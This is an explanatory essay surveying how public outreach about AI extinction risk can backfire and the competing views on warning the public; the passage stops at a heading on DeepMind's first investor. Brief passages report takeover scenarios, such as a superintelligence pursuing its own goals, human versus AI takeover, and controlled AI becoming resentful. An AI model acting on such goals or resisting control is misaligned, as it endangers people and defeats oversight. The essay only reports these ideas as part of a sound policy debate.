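# How outreach about AI risk can backfire, and how to tell from the objections it meets

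## What AI-risk outreach is and when it backfires

AI-risk outreach is any planned effort to persuade people outside the field of AI safety that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause catastrophic harm, or to get them to act on that risk. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing such harm. Many people who build AI work outside that field, so outreach can target engineers at AI companies as well as voters. The gravest risk campaigners have in mind is existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

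Research groups do outreach by publishing papers and briefing officials. Campaign groups such as PauseAI hold protests, political advocacy groups court voters and legislators, and authors write books for general readers. Philanthropic funders pay for much of this outreach. Some staff at AI companies also warn, in essays and interviews, about the systems their employers are building. AI researchers and students mostly encounter the argument in papers and talks, officials in briefings and open letters, and the wider public in books, protests, films and paid media.

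The campaigner Noah Wilson, who uses "AI outreach" only for work aimed at the general public, argues that the great shifts in how societies handled existential risks came when public feeling changed and forced institutions to respond, not through quiet talks among experts. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) also argues for mobilising at least some groups of the public. It cites as precedents the films *The Day After* (1983), about nuclear war, and *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), about the climate, which raised the salience of their subjects (how much an issue weighs with people when they vote or set priorities).

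Outreach about AI risk may make the catastrophe it is meant to prevent more likely. It may make audiences more dismissive of the risk, draw talented people into building AI, or tie the cause to one political party. Organisers who count signatures may believe the outreach is going well even while it does this harm.

### Backfire and failure to persuade

Outreach backfires when it sets back its own aim, compared with what would have happened without it. That comparison is hard to make because nobody can observe the world without the outreach. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives an example. A first-year medical student comes across an injured pedestrian, claims to know first aid and takes charge, so a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance doesn't. Everyone at the scene sees the student helping, but the pedestrian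 gets worse care than if the student had walked on.

A campaigner can set the cause back without annoying any listeners, if someone better would otherwise have spoken. Dalton and Vollmer point out that the first person to talk publicly about the safe development of AI influences how others talk about it, and that people may come to associate the idea with that person's reputation.

What counts as a backfire also depends on the campaign's aim. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" is slang for ordinary people) describes an old worry in the AI safety community that campaigning on everyday concerns such as job loss would push extinction risk out of legislation. The article suggests that these concerns may instead help efforts to address extinction risk. But if the worry came true, a group that wanted rules to prevent extinction would call the campaign a backfire, while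 a trade union might call it a win.

Outreach backfires when it has the opposite of its intended effect, which health researchers call a boomerang effect. For example, people who felt stigmatised by messages about obesity ate more calories and lost motivation to lose weight, according to the literature review *Effectively Communicating About HIV and Other Health Disparities*. Outreach that people ridicule may simply have no effect. In interviews reported in *Perceptions of a drug prevention public service announcement campaign among street-involved youth*, street-involved youth in Vancouver called the Canadian government's *DrugsNot4Me* adverts, which warned young people off drugs, "simplistic" and "ridiculous". The study found no sign that the adverts had changed anyone's drug use. The campaign wasted its money on these viewers, but their ridicule isn't evidence that it led them to take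 more drugs.

A message that does worse than another has not necessarily backfired either. The same review describes an experiment with mock news articles about deaths from colorectal cancer. Black readers reacted more negatively, and were less likely to intend to get screened, when the article compared their group with others than when it reported progress. This shows which article is better to print, but whether the worse one did harm depends on what readers would have intended if they had read neither.

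Even a trial with a control group may not settle whether a programme backfired. In a randomised school trial that followed the diets of adolescents and their parents, the measured effect on mothers' soft-drink intake was the opposite of what was intended. *Changes in adolescents' and parents' intakes of sugar-sweetened beverages, fruit and vegetables* offers four explanations. The mothers may have resisted a perceived threat to their freedom of choice, or talk of how much others drink may have raised the amount they thought acceptable. They may also have reported their intake more accurately than the control group did, or the result may be chance. If either of the last two explanations is right, the programme did the mothers no harm.

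### Adding up the effect over groups

One campaign can win over some people and alienate others, so a verdict on it needs a total. For each group, multiply three quantities, then add up the results:

*Net effect = the sum, over all groups, of (share of people reached × change in attitude or behaviour × weight of the group)*

The share is the fraction of people reached who belong to the group. People count as reached if they notice the campaign in any way, so the sum includes a hostile columnist who reads about a protest as well as the crowd that watched it. The change is the average difference between what members of the group now think or do and what they would have thought or done without the campaign. It is positive if it serves the campaign's aim and negative if it works against it. The weight is how much a given change in one member matters to that aim. An official who drafts AI legislation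 has a higher weight than a passer-by, and a gifted student who goes into capabilities work, the research and engineering that makes AI systems more powerful, probably does too.

Because the first term is a share, the sum is the average effect per person reached, and multiplying it by the number of people reached gives the total effect. If the sum is negative, enlarging the campaign makes matters worse, unless the new audience differs from the old one.

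A message can also work well on average and still harm part of its audience, which researchers call a subgroup effect. *Desire versus Efficacy in Smokers' Paradoxical Reactions to Pictorial Health Warnings* reports that smokers with little confidence in their ability to quit became less intent on quitting after they saw the warnings. Yet the article notes that most research finds a weak positive relation between the fear a message arouses and its acceptance. The average alone would hide the discouraged smokers, whom a health ministry might care about most.

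The sum is only as reliable as its weights, which are judgements. People who disagree about where the danger from AI lies will disagree about whose change of mind matters. The groups also influence one another, since officials watch voters and journalists watch both. Simple addition omits these effects unless someone explicitly includes them.

### Four routes to harm

Cho and Salmon's 2007 typology, which *A Systematic Scoping Review of Media Campaigns* summarises, lists 11 kinds of side effects from public health campaigns, including confusion, needless worry and numbness after repeated exposure. For AI-risk outreach, four broader categories are enough.

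A message can put the listener off. *On presenting the case for AI risk* includes an anecdote about an article on ultrasonic humidifiers. The first version went almost straight from particles to death, with a row of citations after each claim, and readers balked. The writer then began by conceding that the machines don't always emit particles and that the particles may be harmless, before saying that peer-reviewed papers made the danger worth thinking about. Nobody reacted badly to that version.

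Warnings also reach people the speaker would rather not inform. If a residents' newsletter reports that a popular bicycle lock opens with a ballpoint pen, some owners will replace their locks, but some thieves will use the method to steal bicycles. Warnings about AI can backfire this way even without malicious listeners, because someone who hears that a technology could transform the world may decide to help build it.

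Outreach can also backfire by provoking bystanders and opponents, whom the campaign may never have addressed. For example, when parents petition for a lower speed limit outside a school, commuters who had never thought about the road may form a group to oppose the change. The petition could then make a lower limit less likely, even if it persuaded everyone who read it.

Lastly, premature or exaggerated warnings can make the cause less credible later. When a smoke alarm goes off every time someone burns toast, people learn to ignore it, and they suffer for it when there is a real fire. Later campaigns likewise get less of a response for the same effort.

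### Why campaigners seldom see the harm

People who dislike a campaign rarely tell the organizers why. They leave the room or the mailing list, and the supporters who stay report that the events are going well. 80,000 Hours describes a fundraiser who calls on every millionaire likely to be interested before thinking through the objections, and comes across as naive. The fundraiser notices the refusals, but doesn't see that the millionaires are now less willing to meet anyone else with a similar idea.

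Ordinary measures of success do not help much. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), co-written by Luc Brinkman, uses the term "hidden failure" for projects that have users, citations and funding, and that all the founders' friends consider successful, but that achieve nothing or make things worse. Signatures and video views have the same weakness, because they measure attention but not its effects. The people who make a message are also poor judges of how it reads, because they already know what they meant. For example, a medicine leaflet discussed in *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication* showed a pregnant woman under a red circle with a slash, and some readers concluded that the product was a contraceptive.

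The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, a crime-prevention programme, is an unusually well-documented example of harm that went unseen. From 1939 to 1945 it gave boys from working-class districts of Massachusetts counselling, tutoring, outings and regular home visits. Psychologists had matched the boys in pairs, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair joined the programme while the other received no special services. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, recount that follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. A third, 30 years after the intervention, found that the treated men were more likely than the controls to have committed two or more crimes, to show symptoms of alcoholism or signs of mental illness, and to have died before the age of 35. The participants' own evaluations suggested that the programme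 had helped them (McCord, 1978), and the harm showed only when they were compared with the control group.

Welsh and colleagues then traced deaths up to 72 years after the intervention and found that the difference in mortality had faded. Of 235 matched pairs, 220 treated men and 210 controls had died, a difference that could be due to chance. Deaths before 40 did not differ significantly either. The follow-up covered only deaths, so it doesn't rule out the other harms, but it shows that even a 30-year finding may not be final. An open letter about AI has no control group, and its effects on laws and careers may also take years to appear.

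Campaigners can fairly answer that the benefits of outreach are also hard to see, since a civil servant persuaded by a talk may say nothing for years. In an exchange in *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy* ("x-risk" means existential risk), both sides were guessing about effects they could not observe. One held that small protests would make "crazy fringe protestors" most people's first encounter with the subject, which would make them harder to persuade later. The other called this a strong conclusion with no evidence, and argued that small protests are the only way to get to big ones.

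### Barely better than even

The best-known statement of this uncertainty comes from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He then joined the AI company Anthropic, where his wife is a co-founder and president. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, the host Rob Wiblin asked whether a project to reduce AI risk could be 60% likely to help, or whether the odds were closer to 51 to 49. Karnofsky tended to think they were "worse than 51/49", only just above even.

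He was talking about all work on AI risk, including technical research, and about its effects over billions of years. For smaller aims he thought 60 to 40 more reasonable. One of his reasons was that whatever makes it harder for AI systems to seize power may make it easier for the wrong humans to do so. Another was that every AI project has some coalition that wants the exact opposite, so it is easier to turn people against you than in global health, where nearly everyone wants fewer children to die. He added that someone may do great safety work and undo it by annoying one person who matters. 80,000 Hours describes a precedent from medicine in its article on accidental harm. Ignaz Semmelweis realised in 1847 that doctors could save patients by washing their hands, and infections on his unit fell sharply. But he fell out with his hospital, and his colleagues came to regard him as a crank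 and dropped the practice.

*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* presents Karnofsky's remark as a 49% chance that his actions make things worse. That figure is too precise, since he offered no calculation. He also called AI safety a great cause and said he was excited to work on it, and he didn't conclude that people should stop. Wiblin objected that if every kind of safety project doubled in size, one would expect more and better work overall, even if the effect of any single project is hard to predict.

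Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, opened with the same remark and set out the dangers that he personally takes seriously:

- Work on AI policy can go wrong in many directions. It can produce bad regulation, raise the risk of conflict between great powers, or leave power over AI too concentrated or too widely spread.
- Activists can polarise people against the cause.
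- A takeover by humans might be worse than a takeover by AI, and much safety work makes the human kind relatively more likely.
- Attempts to control AI systems could make the systems resentful or mentally unhealthy.
- Future AI systems may matter morally in their own right, which would reduce the value of preventing human extinction and raise the moral cost of controlling them.
- Misleading or feeble work can create a false sense of security, or help with "safety-washing", in which a company looks more careful than it is.
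- As the field grows and turns professional, its honesty and standards of reasoning may slip.
- Research, recruitment, funding and publicity can all speed up capabilities work. Schmied adds that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

He thought there was perhaps a 60% chance that AI safety had done more good than harm so far, though he held that figure very loosely. He left out the danger of crying wolf, reasoning that many safety people no longer predict doom with much confidence. Their caution protects them from that charge, but it protects the cause as a whole less if the public judges it by its loudest advocates.

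Readers of the list proposed additions. One, who writes as titotal, feared that people who accept the arguments might decide extreme acts are necessary and turn to violence. Jamie Harris raised a possibility closer to the sceptics' view, that the risks may prove slight or easy to overcome. In that case, safety work will have delayed the benefits of AI and drawn money and talent from better uses. Such a delay would be a real harm, but if the campaign aimed to slow AI down, the harm would come from its success and so would not be a backfire.

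Anthony DiGiovanni, who gathered similar warnings from Karnofsky and others in *Quotes*, doubts that anyone can weigh these effects against the benefits precisely enough to call a project good or bad on balance without making an arbitrary choice. If he is right, we can't know whether the net-effect sum is positive or negative when its weights must account for the whole future of humanity. We can still use it to answer narrower questions, such as whether officials who attended a briefing were more ready to act a year later than similar officials who did not.

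## The main views on warning the public

People who have argued about AI-risk outreach mostly take one of five positions. Some want to leave the public alone, some want to tell everyone about extinction, and some want to begin with concerns about jobs and children. Others think talk of extinction is itself harmful, or doubt that anyone can tell whether outreach helps. They disagree partly about facts and partly about what would count as success.

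### The case for restraint

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about the politics of AI, argued for restraint in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025. He objects to funders and safety organisations deliberately building a mass movement, which means making AI safety a more prominent public issue and organising those who respond into a constituency that politicians fear. He has no objection to ordinary people worrying about AI. He thinks the field already has credible experts and authentic public support for regulation, and that a clumsy movement would put both at risk.

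Leicht argues that good AI policy changes too quickly for a popular movement to keep up. A movement organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, or around a fixed limit on the computing power used in training, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. The right rules depend, for example, on how competitive Chinese models are and how computing power is split between training models and running them. A small group of experts can switch requests, but people join a popular movement for a particular demand and tend to see a change of demand as betrayal. Leicht's example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united many kinds of Eurosceptic behind one request and, he thinks, could not have moved them on to another. One reader replied that much the same coalition has since regrouped behind the same leader, though he added that expanding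 demands seldom make for good policy.

Movements can survive a change of demand if members can see that they are making progress. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better and anyone can count them. Progress on extinction risk can't be counted this way, and some apparent victories may even be setbacks. If a company stops releasing its most advanced models and uses them only internally, protesters may celebrate, but Leicht thinks the change can be counterproductive.

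He then argues that other causes will displace safety in the movement. Most people who want AI regulated aren't thinking about loss of control. They worry about jobs, inequality or the environment, or dislike technology companies, so organisers have to appeal to those feelings to attract supporters. When the leaders can't explain what members should demand to make AI safer, the movement turns to the easier causes. Politicians can then satisfy its members with any law that looks like AI regulation, whether or not it reduces the danger. *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) gives this worry some support by observing that caring a lot about AI no longer goes with knowing a lot about it.

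Organised support also looks less genuine. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht thinks the moratorium's opponents won because senators believed public anger about it was spontaneous. He argues that a politician cares about 5,000 activists mainly as a sign of what millions of other voters feel. If a journalist shows that a foundation recruited the 5,000, they no longer serve as that sign, and the politician may also dismiss unprompted complaints as astroturfing (a funded campaign presented as spontaneous public feeling).

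Finally, Leicht expects experts to suffer by association. Few people know the field well enough to tell a policy researcher from a protester, and the two often share funders. Research on other causes suggests that a radical flank, the part of a movement with more extreme demands or tactics, can help moderates if the public sees the two as clearly distinct. Leicht doubts that AI safety groups could maintain that distinction.

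He would like many narrow groups, each speaking for people with a real stake in one issue, rather than one broad movement. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has made progress by working on laws against child sexual abuse material. Artists could organise around copyright, and workers around employment. Such groups would be hard to capture because they would have little to drift away from, and their mistakes would not discredit safety researchers. But his own objection about authenticity applies here too. If a donor whose real concern is extinction paid for a copyright campaign, a hostile reporter would have a better story than PauseAI could provide, because PauseAI is open about what it wants.

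The argument also depends on existing public support being enough. Leicht told Transformer that there is a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, and that he has no solution to it. John Sherman, who makes videos about AI risk for a general audience, objected that a small group in San Francisco has no right to decide who hears about a threat to his family. Leicht answered that he welcomes public engagement and opposes only its strategic incubation. The difference between the two isn't obvious, because nearly every popular cause has had paid organisers.

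### The 2023 note of caution

A different argument for restraint comes from a researcher in the field who shared the fear of extinction. In 2023 many leading AI scientists and company heads signed warnings, and governments began to respond. The researcher then suggested that the campaign had succeeded too much and too soon, because AI capable of threatening humanity was probably more than ten years away. If so, by 2028 the public would have seen AI's benefits and many ordinary harms, but no catastrophe. People would remember 2023 as a foolish panic just as the real danger approached, and politicians who had taken a risk by speaking up would be reluctant to do so again.

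The note recommended that campaigners admit they did not know when the danger would come and explain why the work had to begin anyway. It also advised them not to antagonise researchers on bias and other present harms, who might well appear to have been right. A reader objected that even if the danger was 20 or 30 years off, AI would do so many impressive things in the meantime that nobody would think the warnings silly. The writer called this plausible or even likely. Another reader replied that impressive and apparently harmless products would make people less willing to believe in the risk.

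So far the first reader has been closer to the truth. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported in November that some previously sceptical observers had partly changed their minds. The research group METR had just estimated that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, however, and OpenAI, which published richer data about its own work, found only a small increase on a similar measure. In the same month Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. (Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses the best human minds at almost everything.)

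Earlier warnings may deserve little of the credit. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, his posts spread far more widely than similar earlier warnings, which Fortune (2026) attributed largely to timing. When the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak about the dangers, ChatGPT was five months old, data centres were not yet a political issue, and there was no public anger for his warning to add to. Many people outside the field are still unmoved. When Wennerberg asked at a book talk why campaigners against extinction and protesters against data centres have so little to do with each other, the audience laughed (*Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, 2026).

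Nobody can yet say whether the note was right, because it concerned a world in which the danger takes more than ten years to arrive, and only three have passed. Hinton's 2023 forecast was 5 to 20 years, so it can't count as a false alarm before 2043. But some recent warnings have much closer dates. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, said in late 2026 that there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that within a year AI would stop people from going about life normally. A year without such disruption would not refute a 20% forecast, but people who remember only the warning may think it does. The note's advice about dates therefore matters more now than when it appeared.

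### Plain speech to everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, think the public needs to hear the worst. According to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out two weeks after Leicht's essay and became a bestseller. They argue, roughly, that companies can't choose exactly what goals an AI system ends up with, because they train it instead of designing it piece by piece. A superintelligence would be better at pursuing its goals than humans would be at resisting it. It could kill people without hating them, by putting the resources they live on to other uses. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one to try again. They conclude that no company or country should build a superintelligence with anything like present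 methods, and that governments have to stop all of them.

If all of this is true, a milder message is misleading. Someone who hears only that AI carries risks will suppose that a careful company can manage them, or that the right country should develop advanced AI first. The book argues that acting on either idea would end in everyone's death. Readers who reject a step in the argument, for instance because they expect engineers to learn enough from weaker systems, will think the blunt message is misleading. Leicht cites the book's title as a sign of how crude a popular campaign would be.

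Advocates of plain speech also say that quiet persuasion has been tried and hasn't worked well enough. The Biden administration's executive order of October 2023 required some transparency from AI developers, and the EU's AI Act included measures that safety advocates had championed. President Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its law, as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported. Campaigners often mention California's Senate Bill 1047, which covered only very large or costly models and would have required safety plans, yearly outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. AI companies fought it anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Supporters of a movement conclude that moderation doesn't win goodwill. But private persuasion has had some success. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced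 models, and Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access much like that of its employees.

Another version of the case rests on what officials know. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* claims that the people who shape AI policy mostly don't believe the problem exists. ControlAI, a British advocacy group, has built its strategy on a similar belief. In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, the group proposes to design policies to prevent superintelligence, then inform everyone who matters in the democratic process and ask them to take a stand. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, says in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* that experts had warned the group that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction or binding rules. But in little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 lawmakers in the United Kingdom, and 112 backed its campaign. Alfour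 thinks persuasion is the easiest part because lawmakers also want to stay alive, and he thinks most had never heard the argument.

One reader counted 35 members of the House of Commons, out of 650, among the 112 lawmakers. The others sat in the Lords or in the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish assemblies. He picked five of the 35 MPs at random, searched for what they had said about AI, and found one speech on superintelligence. The other MPs had said nothing, or had talked about fake images and data centres. Another reader pointed out that signing a vague statement is easy for a politician, while backing a law that stops companies from making money takes conviction. Alfour's numbers refute the claim that politicians won't listen to warnings that use the word "extinction", but they don't show that the word works better than a milder one, because ControlAI didn't brief a similar set of lawmakers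 without it.

PauseAI accepts that politicians can believe the argument and still do nothing. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes recall a conference in Brussels where the Green politician Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support. A politician who speaks up alone takes all the blame if she is wrong. They compare such a politician to a fund manager, who can survive losing money along with everyone else but not alone. Visible support from concerned voters would make it safer for her to act.

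PauseAI agrees with Leicht that a movement can't rally behind a carefully hedged set of policies. It therefore makes one demand, a pause on the most advanced general-purpose AI under a binding international treaty, which it expects to outlast changes in the technology. It says it would support a better way to prevent catastrophe if one appeared, though Leicht would presumably ask whether its members would follow. PauseAI also lists ways the movement could go wrong, including capture, a reputation for hating technology, and association with violence. To prevent drift, national chapters must accept a charter, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use the name. These rules give PauseAI some control over its chapters, but it can't control what members of the public do after reading its posters.

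PauseAI is still small for a group that hopes to change what is politically possible for governments. It has spent under $600,000 since 2023 and works in more than 15 countries, and its largest protest drew 300 people in London. Da Rui and Fournes also concede that countries agreed to moratoria on human cloning without a strong constituency pushing for them. They think AI is different because companies and states have so much to gain by continuing to develop it.

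Some in this camp consider candour a duty whatever its effects. Alfour told his critics that many people think it dishonest for someone who believes in extinction risk to work on AI policy without clearly stating that belief. ControlAI has also been accused of dishonesty. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Alfour's essay appeared, called the group's earlier campaign against deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) misleading, and suspected that its true purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it had misled anyone. Evidence about how audiences react can't settle this part of the dispute, because people who think silence is a lie would speak even if it lost votes.

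### A coalition around nearer worries

Advocates of a coalition think AI safety has too few supporters to win alone. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing alliances at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that the cause will never outweigh the industry's money and political influence unless it joins with groups that have power of their own. Those groups are angry about surveillance, data centres, and AI's effects on jobs and children. Extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group a 2025 poll covered, so extinction risk may not get onto the political agenda without a coalition.

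McCoy thinks these worries have one cause, which is that a few investors and executives are gathering enormous power and answer to nobody. Someone who fears that her employer will replace her with software has already experienced losing control on a small scale. Sherman would therefore seek out parents and people who live near data centres, and have local people do the talking. Akshyae Singh, who trains video makers to explain AI risk, told Transformer that the field's insiders struggle to speak to people unlike themselves. Women are more than twice as worried about AI as men, according to the same poll, yet they hold few of the field's technical jobs.

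*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology founder new to the field, argues that public pressure over near harms could change the law. Lobbyists do best when a policy is technical and few people are watching. Once it comes up at council meetings and decides elections, lobbying money has less influence because politicians have more to fear from voters. In the United States, more than 800 community groups in 49 states have organised against data centres. The founder contrasts PauseAI's 300 marchers in London with a petition in one small Pennsylvania town, which collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The numbers are not directly comparable, since signing takes much less effort than marching, but the petition did achieve its aim. The article also cites a trial by Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, in which extinction was the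 least effective of the harms at moving people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* also recommends using near harms to build public pressure.

Britain's Online Safety Act is the founder's main precedent. After the death of Molly Russell, a teenager to whom Instagram had shown harmful material, her father's campaign and a coroner's finding turned a debate about bad content into one about how platforms design their products. Parliament passed a law much broader than the case that prompted it, and ministers have kept adding to it despite a repeal petition with half a million signatures. The founder credits the law's survival to cross-party support for child safety.

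The Online Safety Act shows that a law can expand, but it expanded mostly to cover more harms to people who use online services. A law against chatbots that befriend children would have to expand much further before it controlled how a company trains a model that no customer has yet used. The founder's answer is that the public should make the issue impossible to ignore and experts should write the rules. Leicht's argument about capture applies to this arrangement, because the experts would have to win support for limits on training from a crowd that wants cheaper electricity.

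In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), Social Change Lab says it thinks a movement needs five things: shared grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a story to tell, money and networks, and a political system open to change. It found most of these lacking for AI. Hollywood writers had gone on strike over AI scripts, and a wrongful arrest in Detroit had become a rallying point against facial recognition, but nothing connected the two. Cathy Rogers, who works with the group, told Transformer that climate campaigners can disagree about almost everything else because they all want less warming. She wondered whether people with such varied complaints about AI could agree on a similar goal. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expects an alliance of these groups to fill with passionate people who badly misunderstand the problem.

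Some coalitions already exist. PauseAI's British branch organised a march with Pull the Plug, which campaigns on present harms, and the two groups turned out in equal numbers, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. In Pittsburgh, an organiser has brought together a student group, two unions of about a thousand members each and the university's Democrats to seek a treaty between the United States and China. The unions give that coalition a reach few safety groups have. The Democrats' involvement may put off potential Republican allies, and most advocates of a coalition say that keeping the support of both parties is essential.

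### Critics of the extinction message

The critics in this camp believe that talking about extinction is not only a poor way to open but also harmful to the public, even when the audience fully believes the warning, and perhaps especially then.

One complaint is that warnings about AI risk distract people from existing harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow extremely rich. This assumes that attention is scarce, so television coverage of the end of the world takes time from stories such as a wrongful arrest. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States give some reason to doubt this, because stories about existential risk did not reduce participants'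 concern about immediate harms. But the experiments measured what individuals worry about, while Lennard's complaint is about what newspapers cover and legislators do, and newspaper space and legislators' time may be scarcer than individual concern.

Others say the warnings advertise AI. The technology critic Paris Marx has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that hypes what companies sell and plays down more ordinary harms. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball argues that Silicon Valley has long cultivated a myth of brilliant men who build things the rest of us can't understand. He says that people who promise wonders and people who predict doom both proclaim the technology's awesome power, and that interviewers believe them. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how the news media decide who counts as an expert. In LSE's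 *Should you believe the AI hype?* (2026), the philosopher Cristóbal Garibay-Petersen and two co-authors make the related argument that public talk about AI has gone beyond the technology's specifications, which leaves less room for democratic control.

Investors and governments may want a dangerous technology precisely because it is powerful. This weakens the usual reply to the charge that warnings about AI are advertising, which is that no sane company promotes a product by saying it may kill the customers. As an account of motive, the charge fits company heads better than campaigners, who want governments to stop the product from being built at all. Wennerberg, who is not a campaigner, thinks the researchers' fear is sincere. Sincere people can still advertise by accident, and if they do, their outreach backfires. The claim that AI's power is imaginary has become harder to defend. Mother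 Jones describes the most advanced models of late 2026 as already superhuman at mathematics and formidable at breaking into computers, though it also cites critics who take those abilities seriously and still doubt that they will lead to runaway self-improvement.

Brian J. Chen of the research institute Data & Society raised a political objection in 2023, after Britain's AI Safety Summit. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* draws on a history of American policing by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and defined safety as freedom from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made lawful violence by the state more legitimate. Reformers then set about modernising the police, and the long-run result was more prisons. Chen fears a similar result from "safe AI", in which campaigners who think AI companies exploit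 workers and take people's data can ask only for better audits and risk reports, while the exploitation continues with official approval.

Some later events fit Chen's prediction. METR can examine Anthropic only on terms the company accepts, and Anthropic decided which evidence readers of the November report could see. But his objection is stronger against private persuasion than against protest, since campaigners who want a treaty to halt superintelligence and unions that want a say over AI at work aren't asking for better paperwork. Chen would still advise people who care about present harms not to unite with others under the name of AI safety, so he also disagrees with those who advocate a coalition.

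If Lennard or Chen is right, outreach does harm by succeeding. Critics and campaigners can therefore agree on what a campaign did and still disagree about whether anyone should have run it.

### The doubt that anyone can know

Everyone so far claims to know roughly whether outreach helps or harms. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can know, and the remarks he collected in *Quotes* show how hard the question is. Suppose a campaign achieves exactly what it intended, so that voters are alarmed but not hostile, both parties approve, and the government licenses a handful of AI companies. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains that some people would welcome having so few companies because they are easier to regulate and can more easily agree to slow down. She then asks what happens if the companies avoid disaster and a very small group of people holds an enormously powerful technology,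 which she says has historically turned out badly.

Judging whether the licences helped requires comparing the risk of losing control of AI with the risk of tyranny. Wiblin notes that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, and that discussion has not brought their estimates closer together. A survey of voters would not narrow that range either. The licences look well worth having if the chance is near 1 in 2, but reckless if it is near 1 in 1,000.

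The same doubt applies to work that seems safer than campaigning. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, distinguishes safety problems that company leaders and officials can see from those they can't. Leaders are unlikely to release a system while a problem they understand remains unsolved. Solving that problem may therefore bring the release forward and leave less time to work on the problems nobody in charge has noticed, so even useful research could do harm. Karnofsky adds that campaigners can't avoid this doubt just by giving the government more options, since nobody knows who will be in power to use them.

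These arguments don't support restraint, because keeping quiet also has effects on the far future that nobody can estimate. Some organisers take nearly the opposite view, that backfire is overrated and a poor campaign is likely at worst to have no effect, unless it involves violence or destruction. DiGiovanni would ask how they can be so sure about effects they have not seen. Researchers can still study narrower questions, such as how an audience reacts or which career a student chooses.

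### Four disputed facts

The views part on four questions of fact:

- Do warnings that AI could become powerful enough to end humanity draw people into building it who would otherwise have done something else?
- Does talk of extinction make listeners less willing to take the danger seriously than milder talk, or silence, would?
- Does public campaigning turn AI safety into one party's cause, or make genuine concern look bought?
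- Does alarm lead some people to violence, and does their violence discredit everyone else who gives the warning?

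## Whether warnings encourage people to build powerful AI

A warning about advanced AI claims that AI could become immensely powerful within our lifetimes, and that building it too fast or too carelessly could end in disaster. People who accept only the first claim have a reason to build AI, or to pay someone else to. People who accept both may also build it, if they think someone else will anyway and trust themselves to be more careful.

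In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky (2023) imagined someone trying to interest a friend in AI risk. The friend won't care about the danger unless he believes AI will be powerful, so the speaker starts by arguing that it will be. That claim is also easier to understand. The friend comes away convinced of the power but not yet of the danger, and rushes to help the people or country he favours build AI first. He has adopted what Karnofsky calls the "competition frame", which focuses on who builds powerful AI, over the "caution frame", in which a race could leave everyone worse off.

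Karnofsky wrote that he had seen this happen in several significant cases but that he shouldn't give examples, so readers can't check them. Transformer reports that the AI safety field had already worked quietly for years, partly out of concern that public attention might start a race. The histories of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to check than Karnofsky's cases.

### DeepMind's first investor

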